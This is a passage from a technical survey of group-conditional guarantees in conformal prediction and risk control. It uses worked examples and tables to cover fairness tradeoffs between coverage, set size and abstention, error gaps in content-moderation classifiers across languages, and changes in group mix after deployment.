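*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) also notes that the refitting requires solving an optimization problem for each new input, which sometimes takes a lot of computation. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method's prediction sets were significantly larger than optimal in its experiments, partly because the guarantee is stronger.

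### Multivalid coverage and multicalibration

A method can reach 90% coverage in a group without being useful. For example, it could return every label for 90% of the members and an empty set for the rest. Jung and colleagues rule this out by requiring the target coverage among group members who get the same threshold:

P(true label is in the set, given that x is in group g and its threshold is t) = 1 − α.

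They call this multivalid coverage. Their second algorithm, BatchMVP, approaches it by repeatedly adjusting thresholds. It restricts thresholds to a finite list and looks for a group and a threshold value at which coverage is far from the target. It then shifts the threshold for those inputs until their coverage meets the target, and searches again. Each adjustment lowers the average pinball loss by at least a fixed amount. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the algorithm must eventually stop.

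The researchers tested both algorithms on census data from the ten largest US states, with groups defined by race and gender. Both algorithms came closer to the target in each group than either a shared threshold or the most cautious of the separate thresholds did. Calibrating on tens of thousands of people took a few seconds.

The idea comes from research on fair predictions. Predicted probabilities are multiaccurate if the average prediction matches the average outcome in every group. They are multicalibrated if the averages also match among group members who received the same prediction. The term "multicalibrated" comes from a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. BatchGCP and BatchMVP apply these two requirements to quantiles of the score instead of average outcomes.

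### Groups that also depend on the label

The bank might want one guarantee for Spanish speakers who are reporting fraud and another for customers over 65 who are reporting fraud. These groups overlap, and membership in them depends on both the customer and the true label. In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) extended the regression to such groups. They named the method after Wassily Kandinsky's paintings of overlapping circles.

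The regression still has one adjustment per group, but it now produces a threshold for each pair of an input and a candidate label. For a Spanish speaker over 65, the threshold for "report fraud" includes both adjustments, while the threshold for "check balance" includes neither. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below its threshold. A single regression works for all future inputs.

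With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage of every group differs from 1 − α by at most

(1/p_g) × (C√(m/n) + m/n + max(α, 1 − α) × √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)),

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples, compared with 16 times under the earlier bound for BatchGCP. A known lower limit shows that no method can improve on this rate.

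The formula shows how the error shrinks but rarely gives a usable number. For a group with a 5% share, 10,000 calibration examples and δ = 10%, the last term alone is 49 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 956,000 examples. By contrast, a group calibrated separately can get a high-confidence guarantee with a 10% limit from 22 of its own examples. Bairaktari and colleagues also describe a slower version that, like the method of Gibbs and colleagues, refits the regression for each new input and candidate label. Its expected coverage in a group is within m/((n + 1) × p_g) of the target.

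In practice, Kandinsky calibration did better than its bound guarantees. One experiment used online comments that people had marked as toxic or not, with 16 overlapping groups formed from eight demographic attributes and the two labels. When the calibration set had more than 500 comments per group on average, Kandinsky calibration had the smallest average distance from the target coverage. With 250 per group, using a separate threshold for each label did better, but that approach did not improve with more data because two thresholds cannot correct differences among 16 groups.

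The method also works when group membership is uncertain. In a test on income data from 31 US states, it was not given the state each person lived in. A separate model estimated the probability of each state from the other information, and the regression used these probabilities in place of yes-or-no memberships. Average coverage error stayed steady as the researchers added states, but the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered states grew.

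### Two ways to control other losses

Aldirawi and Guo compared two ways of combining overlapping groups when losses can be partial, such as an error measured in disease grades.

The union method calibrates each group using only the candidate labels that would place the input in that group, then merges the resulting sets. A label that belongs to several groups gets the loosest of their thresholds. The single-threshold method calibrates each group using the whole prediction set. It finds the lowest threshold that keeps each group's average loss within that group's limit, then applies the highest of these thresholds to every input.

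Both methods guarantee that each group's expected loss is within that group's limit. The number of groups does not appear in the guarantee, but adding a group can only make the sets larger.

When groups overlap, an error limit that holds for every group may not hold overall. Suppose a third of requests belong only to group A, a third only to group B, and a third to both. If the error rates in these thirds are 20%, 20% and 0%, each group has an error rate of 10%, but the overall rate is 13.3%. A developer who also wants an overall guarantee can add the whole population as another group.

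In one simulation, each example could have any combination of three labels, so there were eight possible answers. Each label had its own group, and examples with no label formed another. The rarest label appeared in 18% of examples, and the error limit was 10%. With 100 calibration examples, a shared threshold missed the right answer for 12.1% of the rarest label's group. The union method missed 6.2%, and a separate threshold for each of the eight answers missed 0.5%.

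That 0.5% is a sign of too little data. About 48% of the eight cells had too few examples for a threshold, so every set included their answers. The average set contained 6.30 of the eight answers, versus 4.59 for the union method. In a separate run of this simulation, Kandinsky calibration exceeded the 10% limit in the rare group when the calibration set was small, which its two-sided margin allows.

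The single-threshold method has an advantage when labels from other groups can reduce the loss. The union method does not account for that reduction during calibration, so its sets are larger than necessary. In another simulation with three labels, the loss was the number of labels that the closest answer in the set got wrong, and the limit was 0.5. With 25,600 examples, the union method's average loss in the worst group was 0.362, with 1.58 answers per set. The single-threshold method's loss was closer to the limit, at 0.497, with 1.31 answers per set.

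### The retinal photographs with overlapping groups

The order was reversed on the retinal photographs, where the limit on the average loss was 0.1. Separate calibration had already cut the loss for severe cases from 0.208 to 0.036. Aldirawi and Guo then defined four partly overlapping groups, which were no disease (grade 0), disease short of the most advanced stage (grades 1 to 3), cases needing referral (grades 2 to 4) and severe cases (grades 3 and 4). The union method kept the average loss in each group between 0.036 and 0.058.

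In a second experiment, with 200 random splits, the union method's sets contained 2.322 grades on average, compared with 2.518 for the single-threshold method. The severe cases needed a threshold close to the maximum, and the single-threshold method applied that threshold to every grade. This made the sets larger and reduced the average loss for healthy eyes to 0.002, far below the limit.

The difference was greater when a group had too few calibration images. The researchers used three quarters of the calibration images to fit corrections to the scores before setting a threshold. This left about 28 severe cases, fewer than the 39 that the method needs. The single-threshold method then returned an average of 4.99 of the five grades per patient. With the same number of images left, the union method averaged 3.77, because only the labels for severe disease entered every set.

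Aldirawi and Guo present these results as a description of one fixed pool of images. They could not verify that the images were absent from the classifier's training data, or that different images came from different patients. The random splits therefore show how the methods compare on this pool, but not how they would perform on future patients.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

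The finest possible grouping would put every input in its own group, giving each patient or request a 90% guarantee. No useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. In *ReCIRC*, Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026) credit this result to Vovk, to Lei and Wasserman, and to Barber and colleagues.

A calibration set contains almost no information about any one exact input. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input for every possible distribution, and a developer calibrates it on 1,000 scans.

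1. Choose a new scan, and any diagnosis at all, however absurd.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only for scans nearly identical to this one. In that world, such scans always have the chosen diagnosis.
3. Make "nearly identical" so narrow that only one scan in a million qualifies. The chance that the calibration set contains such a scan is then at most 0.1%.
4. In the other 99.9% of cases, the calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same prediction set for the new scan.
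5. In the second world the chosen diagnosis is correct, so the set must include it at least 90% of the time. In the real world, the set must therefore include it at least 89.9% of the time.

The choice of diagnosis was arbitrary, so this applies to every diagnosis. With 100 possible diagnoses, the average set for this scan would contain about 90. A rule that ignores the scan and returns all 100 diagnoses 90% of the time, and none otherwise, does equally well.

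The argument applies only when the exact input is very rare, as it is for scans or free text. An input that recurs often, such as the words "check balance", forms an ordinary group with its own calibration examples.

The same reasoning limits guarantees for small groups. If a group has a share of p_g, the calibration set contains none of its members with probability (1 − p_g)^n. A method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α in that group for every distribution must therefore include each label, for members of the group, with probability at least

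(1 − p_g)^n − α.

With 1,000 calibration examples, a 10% error limit and a group that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, the formula requires even the least plausible label to appear in at least about 80% of the group's prediction sets. For a group that makes up 1% of inputs, the formula gives a negative number, so it imposes no minimum.

Unlike the local-support barrier, this restriction also applies to methods that share data between groups, because data from other groups cannot help distinguish the two worlds if they differ only within this group. A useful guarantee for a group that almost never appears in the calibration set therefore requires an assumption, such as that the group resembles its neighbours.

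### Between groups and single inputs

Gibbs and colleagues describe a range of guarantees between overall coverage and coverage at every input. Let f be a function that gives each input a weight. Coverage of exactly 1 − α at every input is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (1 if the set contains the true label, otherwise 0, minus (1 − α))] = 0

for every possible f. Since no useful method can satisfy this for all weightings, the developer chooses a smaller family of functions. A constant weight gives overall coverage. A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group. A bell-shaped weight centred on age 40 gives coverage for people of about that age, counting those closest to 40 the most.

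The method fits the threshold by regression on the same family of functions. If the family consists of all weighted sums of d basic functions, the guarantee is as strong as it is for groups. Families with no finite list of basic functions need a penalty that keeps the fitted threshold from varying too sharply, and the penalty makes the guarantee approximate. Coverage can then differ from the target by an amount that the method estimates. In one simulation, the estimates matched the measured coverage.

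### Learning the groups from data

A developer may have no groups in mind and just want more caution on harder inputs. Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, learn the weight functions from data. For tabular data, they train a random forest to predict the size of the base model's errors and treat each leaf of each tree as a group, so every input belongs to one group per tree. For images, they train a neural network to predict the best threshold for each image and use the network's internal features in place of groups.

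They then fit the threshold as a weighted sum of these groups or features, with an objective that extends the pinball loss to other losses. For any non-negative weighting in the family, the guarantee is

weighted expected loss ≤ α + a term that depends on the penalty.

Without a penalty, the extra term is zero. The penalty can make even the overall guarantee approximate, because overall risk is one of the weightings. A penalty is hard to avoid with many learned features. The image experiment used 1,024 features but had only 798 images for calibration and testing together, so a regression without a penalty could badly overfit the calibration images.

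The task was to mark the pixels in colonoscopy images that belong to polyps (growths in the bowel), missing at most 10% of them on average. Over 100 random splits, the method found 90.6% of polyp pixels on average. Of the pixels it marked, 45.7% belonged to polyps, compared with 39.5% for ordinary conformal risk control.

Marcondes e Resende and colleagues designed ReCIRC to adapt to each input while keeping the overall guarantee exact. A model trained on data separate from the calibration set predicts how each input's expected loss falls as the threshold becomes more cautious. ReCIRC can then convert any risk budget, such as an expected loss of 10%, into a threshold for each input. A clear image might need a threshold of 0.2 to stay within that budget, while a blurred one might need 0.7.

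Ordinary conformal risk control then chooses the budget. If the learned curves are too optimistic and a 10% budget produces an average loss of 13% on the calibration set, the method lowers the budget for every input until the overall limit holds. The overall guarantee therefore does not depend on the quality of the curves, but the guarantee for single inputs does:

expected loss at input x ≤ chosen budget + the largest amount by which the curve for x understates the loss.

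With a budget of 9% and a curve that is up to 4 points too low, an input's expected loss could be as high as 13%. The developer doesn't know how far off the curve is. Comparing the budget with the measured loss in chosen groups can reveal a large error, but errors in opposite directions within a group can cancel out.

The researchers compared the methods on five real datasets with a limit of 0.1, grouping most test inputs by difficulty. For four of the datasets, the table gives the average loss in the worst group, followed by the average prediction size. For insurance costs, size means the width of the predicted range.

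| Dataset | Shared threshold | Adaptive risk control | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp images (pixels) | 0.394, 15,538 | 0.115, 20,258 | 0.109, 22,455 |
| News topics (labels) | 0.172, 5.0 | 0.141, 13.9 | 0.114, 15.4 |
| Printed letters (labels) | 0.286, 3.1 | 0.194, 6.1 | 0.185, 2.2 |
| Medical insurance costs (width) | 0.202, 9,199 | 0.206, 8,459 | 0.128, 6,559 |

ReCIRC had the lowest worst-group loss on every dataset, although its lead over adaptive risk control was sometimes small enough to be due to chance. All three methods had similar results on the fifth dataset, which concerns superconductors. On the news data, the overall loss was 0.1075 for adaptive risk control, slightly above the limit, and 0.0952 for ReCIRC.

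Prediction sets for the news topics became three times as large as with a shared threshold, because the difficult articles needed many more labels. Those for the letters became smaller, because the easy images needed only one label each.

On the letters, the hardest group's loss is 0.185, far above the limit, even though the overall loss is within it at 0.0985. Every set contains at least one letter, so the loss on easy images stays close to zero whatever the budget. Because these images lower the overall loss, calibration raises the budget above 0.1 for all inputs.

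## Demographic groups, abstention and fairness

When the groups are demographic, unequal error rates become a question of fairness. A classifier that abstains passes its doubtful cases to a person, which usually lowers the overall error rate on the cases it still answers. But abstention can also widen the gap in error rates between groups, and in some groups it raises the error rate.

### How abstaining can widen a gap

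Raising the threshold removes the least confident answers. A group's accepted error, the error rate among its answered inputs, falls only if the group's removed answers were wrong more often than the ones that remain. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 loan applications, 900 from group A and 100 from group B.

| Confidence | Group A, right | Group A, wrong | Group B, right | Group B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
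| Low | 120 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Medium | 250 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| High | 445 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The threshold then has opposite effects on the two groups:

| Confidence needed for an answer | Accepted error, everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 12.7% | 9.4% | 42.0% |
| Medium or high | 6.7% | 3.5% | 49.1% |
| High | 3.6% | 1.1% | 54.5% |

In group B, the classifier gets a third of its low-confidence answers wrong and more than half of its high-confidence ones. A developer who wants an overall error below 5% on accepted answers would choose the threshold in the last row, where more than half of the accepted answers for group B are wrong. A separate threshold for group B would not help, because none brings the group's error below 42%. The classifier could meet a 5% limit for group B only by abstaining on the whole group.

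Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. In each of their five datasets, an attribute usually goes with a particular label. One dataset contained chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was a support device such as a chest tube. Doctors commonly treat the fluid with a tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. The other datasets paired hair colour with gender, bird type with background, toxic comments with mentions of Christianity, and logical relations between sentences with negation words.

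As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group often did not benefit. On the hair-colour photographs, the worst group's error on accepted inputs rose steadily, and on three datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the sentence pairs, abstaining on half of the inputs cut the worst group's error from 35% to 25%, while the second-worst group's error fell from 23% to 5%.

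Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers, drawn at random regardless of group. In the loan example, 455 right and 17 wrong answers drawn this way would include about 30 right and 6 wrong for group B, an error rate of 16% instead of 55%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst groups.

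### The role of accuracy before abstention

The explanation in Jones and colleagues' paper rests on the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold τ, answers with a margin of at least τ are right, those at −τ or below are wrong, and the classifier abstains on everything in between. If F is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, then

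accuracy among answers = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a large family of symmetric distributions including the normal, abstaining more never raises a group's accepted error if its error rate before abstention is at most 50%, and never lowers it if that rate is above 50%. The table applies the formula to three groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

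| Average margin | Error with no abstention | Accepted error at τ = 1 | Answer rate at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |

Abstention helps the groups in the top two rows, but the gap between them grows from 24.2 to 27.4 points, and the group with more errors gets fewer answers. Results can be worse when distributions are lopsided. Group B in the loan example got worse even though its error started below 50%, and so did the worst groups on the X-rays and bird photographs over part of the range.

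Because the problem starts with unequal accuracy between groups, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce that inequality to zero during training. They used group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The worst group's accuracy then improved consistently as the classifier abstained more. The method needs group labels for the training data, but not for new inputs.

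Later work looks more closely at which people models abstain on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that when a subgroup is too small to support a prediction, the system should follow the broader subgroup it belongs to instead of abstaining. It also cites a 2021 result that a classifier that has to decide every case cannot always give two groups the same error rates for each true label, so fairness may require some freedom to abstain.

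### The case for equal coverage

For prediction sets, the standard proposal is to give every demographic group the same coverage. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, called this equalized coverage and achieved it by calibrating each group separately. They argue that this separates a statistical question from a political one. The prediction set honestly represents the uncertainty about each person, and the decision-maker chooses how to act on it.

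One example uses survey data on 15,656 Americans to predict how much medical care people use. The model returns a range of values instead of a set of labels, and the range should contain the true value 90% of the time. With one shared threshold, the ranges contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people, and had the same width for both groups. With a separate threshold for each group, coverage was 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people, and the average range was 15% wider for white people than for non-white people.

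A better score removed most of the coverage gap between the groups without using any group information. With quantile regression, which lets the interval width vary from person to person, a shared threshold gave coverage of 90.5% and 89.4% in the two groups.

Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection that unequal widths are themselves unfair. They reply that a wider range shows that the model's predictions are less certain for a group, which may prompt someone to collect more data or measure better features, and that hiding the difference would remove that incentive.

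### What people do with prediction sets

That defence assumes that the person who receives a larger set can make good use of it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this in randomized trials with 600 paid participants, who gave 30,000 answers in total. There were three tasks:

- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with groups defined by the person's apparent age
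- naming an occupation from a short biography, with groups defined by gender
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, also with groups defined by gender.

Participants had to choose one label. Some worked without help, and others saw a prediction set with a 90% coverage target, calibrated with either a shared threshold or one threshold per group. For each group, the researchers compared the odds of a right answer with and without the set. They divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means every group benefited equally.

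| Task | Coverage gap in points, shared / separate | Set size gap in labels, shared / separate | Ratio of benefits, shared / separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 / 2.6 | 0.75 / 3.16 | 1.26 / 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 / 0.0 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 1.12 / 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 / 0.6 | 0.07 / 0.71 | 1.01 / 1.28 |

On every task, equalizing coverage across groups widened the gap in how much the lists helped people. The model is less accurate for some groups, so equal coverage requires longer lists for them, and longer lists are less helpful. With a separate threshold for each group, the odds of a right answer about older people in the photographs were 9% lower than with no help, although the difference was not statistically significant.

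Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal set sizes, but their own data only partly support this. They tested sets calibrated to a chosen average size, with no coverage guarantee. On the biographies, the average set size differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with separate thresholds. The ratio measures improvement, not final accuracy, so help that closed an existing gap would still count as unequal.

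*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five calibration methods and four tasks, with language models in place of the human participants. As in the human trials, separate thresholds spread the benefits less evenly than a shared one, but the size of the effect differed. For voices with separate thresholds, one group's improvement in odds exceeded the other's by 28% with people and 79% with the model. On all four tasks, methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to spread the benefits less evenly, and methods with smaller set size gaps tended to spread them more evenly, though each of these trends is based on five points.

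Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group. They prefer to cluster labels of similar difficulty and give each cluster its own threshold. This method balanced fairness and usefulness well in their tests, but it does not provide a guarantee for any demographic group.

The advice suits tasks where a person must pick one label from the set. When a doctor instead orders a test for every diagnosis in the set, an extra label adds one test, but a missing label can mean a missed disease. Coverage then affects the patient directly, and a group with lower coverage is worse off.

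### Why the criteria conflict

Equal coverage, equal set size, equal answer rates and equal accepted error conflict whenever the classifier is less accurate on one group than on another. Suppose the true label is the classifier's top choice for 90% of an easy group, its second choice for 7% and its third for 3%. For a hard group, the figures are 60%, 20% and 10%, and the true label ranks lower for the remaining 10%. Suppose also that answering only the most confident quarter of inputs in each group cuts accepted error from 10% to 1% in the easy group and from 40% to 10% in the hard group.

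| What the developer equalizes | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Set size, at two labels | 97% coverage | 80% coverage |
| Coverage, at 90% | 1 label | 3 labels |
| Answer rate, at 25% | 1% accepted error | 10% accepted error |
| Accepted error, at 10% | 100% answered | 25% answered |

A developer could equalize the groups' answer rates and accepted errors by treating the easy group worse. If the classifier answered a random quarter of the easy group's inputs, both groups would have a 25% answer rate and a 10% accepted error. That would discard three quarters of the easy group's answers without helping anyone in the hard group. Only a better classifier for the hard group would reduce the conflict between equalizing answer rates and equalizing accepted errors without discarding answers this way.

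*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same true label, and finds that this is generally incompatible with equalized coverage, which requires each group to have the same overall coverage. For example, prediction sets might contain the right answer for 80% of sick people and 95% of healthy people in each of two groups. If 10% of the first group and 50% of the second are sick, overall coverage is 93.5% in the first and 87.5% in the second.

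### Fair risk control for many groups

Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, put many such criteria into one form. The developer chooses a quantity s that should stay near zero, such as a group's miss rate minus its limit, and a family of functions g that pick out the groups. The requirement is

E[s × g] ≤ tolerance, for every g in the family.

The groups may overlap. Also, s and g may be lists of numbers instead of single numbers, so the framework can cover outputs such as a language model's probabilities for every possible next word.

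Like BatchMVP, the algorithm corrects one violation at a time until none remains. The proven bound on the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. The finite-sample version uses fresh data at each step, so halving the tolerance can require about 16 times as many examples.

One application makes a language model complete "He was a" and "She was a" with professions such as "doctor" equally often. For each group of prompts, the guarantee is

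share of the group × |probability of the words in the group − overall probability| ≤ tolerance.

The guarantee depends on the group's share, so it is weaker for small groups, as any overall guarantee is. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with a 40% share can differ from the average by up to 2.5 percentage points, and a group with a 2% share by up to 50 points.

Aldirawi and Guo (2026) limit the expected loss within each group directly, so the guarantee does not weaken as the group shrinks. *FedCF* (2025) instead limits the difference between groups, for example in how often the prediction set contains a favourable label such as "approve". Tightening this limit produced larger sets.

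### Missing labels, the law and the choice of groups

Calibrating by group requires knowing who belongs to each group, and the records are often incomplete or wrong. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the population and a system records everyone's group correctly 90% of the time, with errors at random. The recorded group B then includes 9% of the population who belong there and another 9% who don't. A 10% error limit for the recorded group allows an error rate of up to 20% among the half who belong there. Kandinsky calibration can use estimated membership probabilities instead.

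The law can also make per-group guarantees harder to provide. Romano and colleagues note that legislation sometimes forbids a decision-maker to know or use a protected attribute such as race or sex, as a precaution against discrimination. They argue that ignoring the attribute can itself be unfair. For example, women are less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a future violent crime, so a gender-neutral score can overstate a woman's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools.

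Separate thresholds require each person's demographic attribute at every decision. Aldirawi and Guo's single-threshold method needs the attribute only in the calibration data, because it applies the most cautious group's threshold to everyone. In the example of the easy and hard groups, everyone would get three labels, although one is enough for the easy group. The law might also forbid using the attribute in calibration data.

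The choice of groups also determines which failures stay hidden. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal coverage for women and men can coexist with large gaps within single occupations. If half of the women work in an occupation where their coverage is 98% and the other half in one where it is 82%, coverage for women as a group is 90%.

A comparison of average set size between groups can reverse when occupation is taken into account. Suppose women's sets average 2.2 labels in an easy occupation and 5.2 in a hard one, while men's average 2.0 and 5.0. Women's sets are larger in both occupations. But if 80% of the women and 20% of the men work in the easy occupation, women's sets are smaller overall, averaging 2.8 labels compared with 4.4 for men.

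Gao and colleagues propose a method that, in each occupation, raises the scores of the better-covered sex and lowers those of the other. Calibrating by sex then restores the guarantee for women and men, while the gaps within occupations shrink. To use the method, someone must still decide that occupation matters.

### Screening for abuse and harmful content

Online platforms use classifiers to find hate speech, threats and other harmful content. These classifiers can flag harmless content (a false alarm) or let harmful content through (a miss). A limit on the false alarm rate covers only harmless content, and a limit on the miss rate covers only harmful content, but each rate is still an average over dialects, languages and kinds of harm.

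A classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still miss most hateful texts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On a dataset where most of the hate was implicit, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service flagged 39.1% of all harmless texts in the same dataset, but its false-alarm rate was much higher for texts about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of 400 such texts, half of which were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

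The best-known evidence on dialect is a 2019 finding, cited by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) did not test abuse screening, but it found a related bias in emotion recognition. The best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American Vernacular English.

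Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using cases that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or profanity, and the harmless ones were designed to resemble hate, so false alarms were far more common than they would be on ordinary messages. The table shows some results for the two strongest systems.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, false alarms | Qwen3Guard 8B, misses | PolyGuard, false alarms | PolyGuard, misses |
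|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Hindi speakers get the lowest false-alarm rate from both models, but also the least protection from hateful statements. A simple keyword list had no false alarms in Hindi because it flagged nothing, so it missed every hateful statement.

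An overall limit on misses would not have exposed the problem. If 95% of the hateful messages on a platform were in English and 5% in Hindi, Qwen3Guard would miss 12.0% of them overall. This would meet a 15% limit, even though the model would miss more than three quarters of the hateful messages in Hindi.

Two of the three authors work for a company that builds such systems, and the models were designed to screen chatbot requests, not hate speech. Chance also inflates gaps between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that ten languages with identical 10% error rates and 100 test cases each would show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst. Qwen3Guard's gap of nearly 70 points, with about 140 hateful cases per language, is far too large to be explained by chance.

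The language a model handles worst is not always obvious in advance. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages and cultures, found that PolyGuard and another multilingual model missed harm most often in English.

Detection also varies by kind of harm. In *BELLS-O* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service detected an average of 74% of harmful prompts across 11 categories, but only 38% in the worst category. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) held every model to the same 5% limit on false alarms. The developers' own system caught 93.2% of chatbot responses involving self-harm, while the best competing model caught 51.4%, so a platform could not choose between them on the false-alarm limit alone. The differences can be even larger within one language. On 60 Arabic self-harm items in *SalamahBench* (2026), three screening models caught 91.7%, 23.3% and 5.0%.

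Some harms fall outside a system's categories. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the screening model ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, had fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but missed 50.2% of harmful items. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), OpenAI's service had no specific category for hate speech in images and caught 4.3% of it. A guarantee calibrated only on the harms a policy lists would not cover other harms.

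Passing uncertain cases to human moderators makes protection depend on how many moderators read each language. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied 540,000 tweets in eight languages from one day in 2022. Flagging the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores would meet a 5% false-alarm limit but catch only about half of the hateful tweets. Only about one flagged tweet in 22 would be hateful, and moderators would have to sort through the rest. In a simulation using Twitter's reported staffing, moderation meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated.

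Guaranteeing a maximum miss rate for each language separately would require labelled hateful examples in each one, and such examples are rare. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. At those rates, finding the 22 examples needed for a high-confidence 10% limit on the miss rate would take about 7,600 randomly chosen tweets per language for hate speech and about 88,000 for violent hate speech.

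## Changed group mixes, distribution shift and checks in use

Every guarantee described so far assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the calibration examples. After launch, a group can become more common, as when lock requests double because the assistant's maker starts selling smart locks. Limits for each true label or attribute still hold after this kind of change. The inputs within a group can also change, as when people start phrasing lock requests differently. In general, no limit is then guaranteed to hold without new labels or an extra assumption.

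### When only the mix changes

Let q_g be the new share of group g. If the error rate within each group stays the same, then

new overall risk = sum over all groups of q_g × R_g.

The shares add up to 1, so if every R_g is at most α, the weighted sum is at most α for any new mix. An overall guarantee may not hold when the mix changes. For example, an assistant that gets 1% of music requests and 60% of lock requests wrong has an overall error rate of 3.95% when lock requests make up 5% of the total. If their share rises to 10%, the overall rate rises to 6.9%, which exceeds a 5% limit.

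deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives a bound on the change:

change in overall error ≤ share of traffic that moves between groups × (highest group error − lowest group error).

Here 5% of the traffic moves and the two error rates are 59 points apart, so the bound is 2.95 points, which equals the actual rise. If every group had met a 5% error limit, the error rates could have differed by at most 5 points, and the same move could have changed the overall rate by at most 0.25 points.

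When the groups are true labels, this kind of change is called label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that separate calibration by true label stays valid under label shift but makes the prediction sets larger. Limits by predicted label are less reliable under label shift. In the bank example, doubling the balance checks raised the share of transfer predictions that were wrong.

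A developer who only needs the overall guarantee can instead reweight the calibration set. If lock requests have doubled from 5% to 10%, each lock example counts twice and each music example counts 0.90/0.95 times. The new shares are usually unknown, so *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) estimates the weights and accounts for their uncertainty to keep a high-confidence guarantee.

### A changed mix on ARC

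Salem and colleagues tested a changed group mix on the ARC science questions in July 2026, with a 10% limit on accepted error and a 5% failure probability. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds and calibrated on equal numbers of each. In the test set, 50% of the questions were hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. They compared one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each difficulty group, without the tree they used elsewhere.

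| Model | Difficulty judged by | Violations, shared threshold | Violations, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | its own confidence | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | its own confidence | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | its own confidence | 15% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama's confidence | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen's confidence | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen's confidence | 39% | 7% |

As before, a violation means an error rate above 10% among all answered test questions. The paper's introduction describes the 47% as violations of a per-group limit, but its evaluation rules define violations by overall error. The averages fit the evaluation rules, since Qwen3-4B's overall error averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points and so should exceed 10% a little less than half the time. The experiment therefore shows that a changed group mix can break an overall limit and that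 separate thresholds can prevent this, but it doesn't measure how often a single group exceeded the limit.

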